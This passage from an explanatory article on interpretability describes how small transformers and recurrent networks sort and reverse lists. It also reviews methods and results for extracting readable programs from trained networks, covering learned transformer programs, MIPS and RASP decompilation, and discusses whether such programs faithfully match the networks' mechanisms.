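```

For the list 8, 3, 5, the steps give these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
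|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the list | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Smaller numbers | 3 and 5 | none | 3 |
| Rank | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Number whose rank equals the position | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Attention computes averages, so counting takes an extra step. Suppose each position also attends to a start token with value 1, and all the numbers have value 0. The 8 then attends equally to the start token, the 3 and the 5, and gets an average of 1/3. An MLP can convert this to a count of 2.

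Repeated numbers require a small change to the ranking rule. In the list 5, 3, 5, both 5s have rank 1, so no number would move to position 2. If a number's rank also includes the equal numbers that come before it, the second 5 gets rank 2 and the list is sorted correctly.

The one-layer sorting transformers described earlier look up the next larger number instead. This takes one round of attention per number written, while rank counting sorts the whole list in two rounds. Rank counting also requires every position to have access to the whole list. In a transformer that writes one number at a time, the first position in the list 8, 3, 5 has no access to the 3 and the 5, so the model can't count them there.

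### Training a transformer that converts into code

The Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into transformer weights, but there is no simple way to turn an arbitrary transformer's weights back into a short program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids this problem by restricting the transformer before training so that the trained model always corresponds to a program.

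The residual stream of such a transformer stores named variables in separate slots. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Its matching rule pairs each possible setting of the query variable with exactly one setting of the key variable, and the head copies the value variable from the nearest match. Some heads count matches instead of copying. Each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs, and a final set of weights adds up the evidence for each possible answer.

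Ordinary training works by small changes, so it can't adjust all-or-nothing choices such as which variable to read. The transformer instead starts with a mixture of all the options, and training gradually gives one option more weight until it dominates. A script then keeps only that option and converts the transformer to Python code.

On sequences of at most eight tokens, the best programs got 99.83% of the output tokens right for sorting and 99.79% for reversing a list. The code is readable line by line, but it contains neither of the two sorting methods above. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines, not counting the final weights, and found that it combines many hints about which token belongs in each place. For example, one head checks whether the list contains a 1 when the program fills the first two places, and whether it contains a 4 when the program fills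 places three to six. Finding the number makes it a more likely answer for those places.

The restrictions help explain this. A head that pairs each query value with one key value can't select all the numbers smaller than 4. That would take a separate head for each smaller value, and further steps to add up the counts. The researchers tried letting a query value match several key values, which gave similar accuracy but code that was harder to understand.

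Accuracy fell when the researchers doubled the maximum length and the vocabulary to 16. To find out why, they studied reversal, for which a short program exists. Its first head finds the end of the list, a lookup table calculates the opposite position, and the second head copies the number from there. They set parts of this program by hand and trained the rest, using three seeds for each case.

| Parts left to training | Output tokens right |
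|---|---|
| Everything | 23%, 24%, 24% |
| Contents of the lookup table and the final weights | 99.9%, 99.9%, 81% |
| The same, plus the first head's choice of variables | 36%, 44%, 42% |
| The same, plus the first head's matching rule | 99%, 84%, 78% |
| The same, plus the second head's choice of variables | 17%, 14%, 20% |
| The same, plus the second head's matching rule | 38%, 40%, 19% |

The last four rows differ from the second row only in the additional part. The restricted transformer can represent the short program, but training rarely finds the attention settings it needs.

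The high scores on short lists also hide failures. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new networks of this kind on lists of one to six numbers between 0 and 4. There are only 19,530 such lists, few enough to test them all easily. Their best sorting network was right on every list in a random test sample, but of the networks they trained from five seeds with their chosen training data, only one sorted every possible list. Their selected program for reversing lists got 99.79% of complete answers right on the sample but failed on a list of only three numbers.

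Sharpening the choices can also lower accuracy, because later parts of the network may have adapted to the mixtures. Lee and colleagues therefore test the trained mixture, the sharpened network and the Python code separately.

### Turning a recurrent network into a state machine

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) start from recurrent networks without such restrictions. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that learns a task with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights in ways that don't change the network's behaviour, much as ARC rescales its neurons. Next, it treats the network as a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input.

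Suppose a network tracks the largest number so far in a list and stores a maximum of $m$ as $1.5m+0.2$. As it processes the list 2, 5, 3, its hidden state becomes 3.2, then 7.7, and stays at 7.7. Other lists produce the states 1.7 and 6.2. The distances between these values are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the states as 1, 2, 4 and 5. The table of state transitions then has entries such as "state 2, input 5, next state 5". MIPS searches for a formula that fits the table and inserts it into a Python loop.

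The benchmark has no sorting or reversal task, but it does have tasks for finding the smallest and the largest number so far. For each of these two tasks, MIPS found a network that stores a single number between steps and has one hidden layer with two neurons. Both networks had perfect test accuracy, but MIPS did not extract a correct program from either. It succeeded on 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks overall.

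Michaud and colleagues don't explain these two failures. One likely cause is the formula search, which tries only formulas of up to six symbols and has no operation for the maximum. The shortest obvious route uses

$$h+x+|h-x| = 2\max(h,x),$$

where $h$ is the stored maximum and $x$ the new number. In the notation that MIPS uses, the left side takes eight symbols, and the search has no division to halve the result. If the search finds no formula, MIPS fills the gap with a single variable and outputs a program that runs but gives wrong answers.

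Noise is another possible cause. In some networks, the states don't form clean clusters, so a few entries in the table are wrong and no simple formula fits the whole table. The researchers say that many of the method's failures were near misses. Whatever the cause, the two-neuron update that ARC worked out by hand for a running maximum shows that an automatic search can miss a mechanism that is simple for a person to describe.

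### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers of the standard GPT-2 design. They use a version of RASP in which `aggregate` takes softmax averages, as attention does, and `select` can use any table of scores.

The method first translates the whole transformer into a program, in which each path by which information can reach a layer becomes a variable. The program computes the same outputs as the transformer if a fixed linear formula can replace layer normalisation, which is only approximately true in practice. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A transformer with one layer and four heads became a program of 56 lines, while one with four layers and four heads per layer became a program of about 16 million lines.

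Next, the researchers remove as many connections as possible by putting an adjustable gate on each one and training the gates to close while keeping the outputs similar to the originals. Where they can, they also replace the remaining tables and MLPs with standard operations such as "select equal tokens". They count an extraction as successful if the program and the transformer make the same predictions throughout the answer on at least 90% of inputs. Because this measures agreement with the transformer, the program should also reproduce the transformer's mistakes.

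The extracted sorting program uses the next-larger rule, followed by an MLP that picks the number with the most attention. After the largest number, attention spreads evenly over many tokens, as in the one-layer networks described earlier, but here the MLP turns this spread into the end marker, which stops the program.

The researchers found a program that reverses lists by matching tokens. To reverse 7, 3, 9, 4, a transformer that has just written 9 can find the 9 in the original list and copy the number before it, which is 3. The reversal program that Friedman and colleagues used in their experiment calculates positions instead. The two programs give the same answer as long as no number repeats.

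The sorting program is only a few lines long, but it is more complex than its length suggests. One line contains a table of scores for every pair of tokens, and another contains an MLP that the researchers could not replace with a standard operation. They had to inspect both by eye. Under ARC's surprise accounting, everything in the table that had to be right would count towards the length of the explanation.

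### Do networks that handle longer lists contain shorter programs?

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They used both algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, and formal languages, where the transformer must predict which symbols may come next under a fixed set of rules.

| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Program extracted |
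|---|---|---|
| 8 algorithmic tasks | Yes | 8 |
| 3 algorithmic tasks | No | 0 |
| 14 formal languages | Yes | 9 |
| 3 formal languages | No | 0 |

Extraction succeeded for 17 of the 22 tasks on which the networks generalized to longer inputs, and for none of the six on which they didn't. If extraction and generalization were unrelated, the chance of all six being among the 11 failures would be about 1 in 800. The researchers take this as support for an earlier conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs.

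The first of the comparison's two weaknesses is that the groups contain different tasks, and a hard task may prevent both generalization and extraction. Comparisons within one task are better evidence. The researchers report that the random seed, the architecture and the amount of training all affect how well a transformer generalizes, and with it whether extraction works. Gatmiry and colleagues likewise found that the starting weights largely determine whether a two-layer transformer sorts longer lists.

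A more serious problem is that the researchers also extracted and scored the programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A transformer that breaks down beyond 50 tokens makes irregular mistakes there, and a program has to reproduce them to count as a match. The transformer could therefore fail this test even if it follows a short program on all the lengths it trained on. Repeating the extraction on inputs of at most 50 tokens would show whether it does.

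A failed extraction is weak evidence, since extraction failed for five of the languages on which the transformers generalized. For one of these, the linear formula for layer normalisation did not work.

A short program doesn't guarantee generalization either. Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage networks also attend mostly to the next larger number, but they get worse on longer lists because they separate close numbers poorly. Program length doesn't measure that difference, which lies in the entries of the score table.

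*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) cautions that training may not find a short program even when one exists. The failed reversal runs in Friedman and colleagues' experiment are an example, although their restricted transformers are harder to train than ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues' results therefore support the narrower claim that transformers which generalize often compute something close to a short program.

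### Matching the outputs and matching the mechanism

A program can match a network's outputs perfectly without describing how the network works. Michaud and colleagues also gave their tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then a new language model from OpenAI. It saw only example inputs and outputs, and it wrote correct programs for finding the smallest and the largest number so far in a list. These programs agree with the trained networks on the test data, but GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the networks, so its success is no evidence of how they work.

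Attention patterns offer a comparison beyond outputs. Weiss and colleagues compared the patterns of trained transformers with those of RASP programs they had written for the same tasks. The similarity varied by task, and for reversal the patterns matched only partly, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out.

In Friedman and colleagues' approach, the code matches the sharpened network by design, because it is a direct transcription of it. But the code describes only that network, and an ordinary transformer trained on the same lists may sort them in a completely different way. A faithful transcription can also be too long to understand as a whole. When Lee and colleagues traced wrong answers through programs of more than 2,000 lines for a different task, they could explain individual mistakes but not the full algorithm.

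MIPS takes the program's variables from the network's hidden states, so they represent what the network stores between steps. It doesn't show how the neurons calculate the next state, and the final test checks only whether the program gives the right outputs. The researchers also proved that one program, which adds binary numbers, is correct for every input of a fixed length, but the proof doesn't cover the network that the program came from.

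Huang and colleagues have the strongest evidence about ordinary transformers, because their program starts as a translation of the transformer's own weights and they remove a part only if the outputs barely change. Later steps weaken this link to the weights by training some replacement MLPs to imitate the original outputs and adjusting some tables to have simpler entries. A replacement could produce the right outputs by a different method than the transformer uses, and the program may disagree with the transformer on up to 10% of inputs.

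A stricter test would force the attention onto the same wrong number in both the transformer and the program. If the program describes the mechanism correctly, both answers should change in the same way. Repeating this for many lists and targets would test the program on cases its extraction did not cover.
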